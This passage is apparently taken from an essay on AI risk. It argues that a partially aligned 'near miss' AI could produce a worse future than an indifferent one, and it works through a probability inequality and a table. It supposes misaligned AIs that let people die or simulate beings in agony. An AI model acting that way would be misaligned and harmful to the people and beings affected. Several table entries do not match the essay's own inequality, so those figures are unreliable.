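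People's survival would be evidence that an AI is fully aligned, because a fully aligned AI would keep people alive and a misaligned one usually wouldn't. One argument for optimism concludes that if people survive, the AI is probably aligned, but that holds only if full alignment was likely enough to begin with. Suppose 2 per cent of misaligned AIs would keep people alive. If the chance of full alignment is 10 per cent, the AI is misaligned in only 15 per cent of the futures where people survive, but if the chance is 1 per cent, that share rises to 66 per cent.

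Another reply is that caring about people usually includes not wanting them to suffer. Tomasik notes that even the AI in *MisconfiguredMinds* might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, such as physical torture. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand which things are sentient and create fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned AI would.

But an AI could adopt what people want without adopting that aversion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that picked up concepts indiscriminately from human writing would care roughly as much about hell as about heaven. People's aversion to suffering is also selective, as their treatment of farm animals suggests. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in such failings. On that view, even an AI that gave a large weight to what people now want might produce a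 bad future.

The most important reply is that an indifferent AI might create suffering too. It might simulate people or animals in unbearable pain because the simulations were useful, and nothing in its objective would count against doing so. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) observes that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. If indifference leads to a future with negative value, a little care could improve it with little loss to the AI's other aims. An AI that gives human preferences a weight of one in a million would switch to painless methods if this prevented V from falling by 1 and set back its other aims by less than about a millionth.

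### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a partially aligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of having an accurate human term, which secures practically all the achievable value. Otherwise it is either a near miss or no better or worse than an indifferent AI. These numbers are invented for illustration. Let n be the chance of a near miss, −B its value and −I the value of the future an indifferent AI would create. Partial care is then worse than indifference, on average, if

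n(B − I) > 0.1(1 + I)

The table shows how likely a near miss has to be to reverse the ranking.

| Value of a near miss | If an indifferent AI's future is worth 0 | If it is worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20% | never |
| −1 | 10% | 30% |
| −10 | 1% | 1.6% |
| −10,000 | 0.001% | 0.0015% |

If a near miss is as bad as the best future is good, and indifference produces zero value, then partial care is worse than indifference only if near misses are at least as likely as successes. If a near miss is worth −10,000, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough, and nobody can rule out a probability that small.

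The bottom row assumes that the AI spends the whole universe on misery. If it spends only 138 galaxies on its faulty human term, and harm is proportional to the resources used, V falls by at most 0.00007. No probability of a near miss would then make partial care worse than indifference. But if a few billionths of the universe are enough to bring V close to a floor of −1, the same 138 galaxies could lower V to almost −1, and partial care would become worse than indifference once near misses were about as common as successes.
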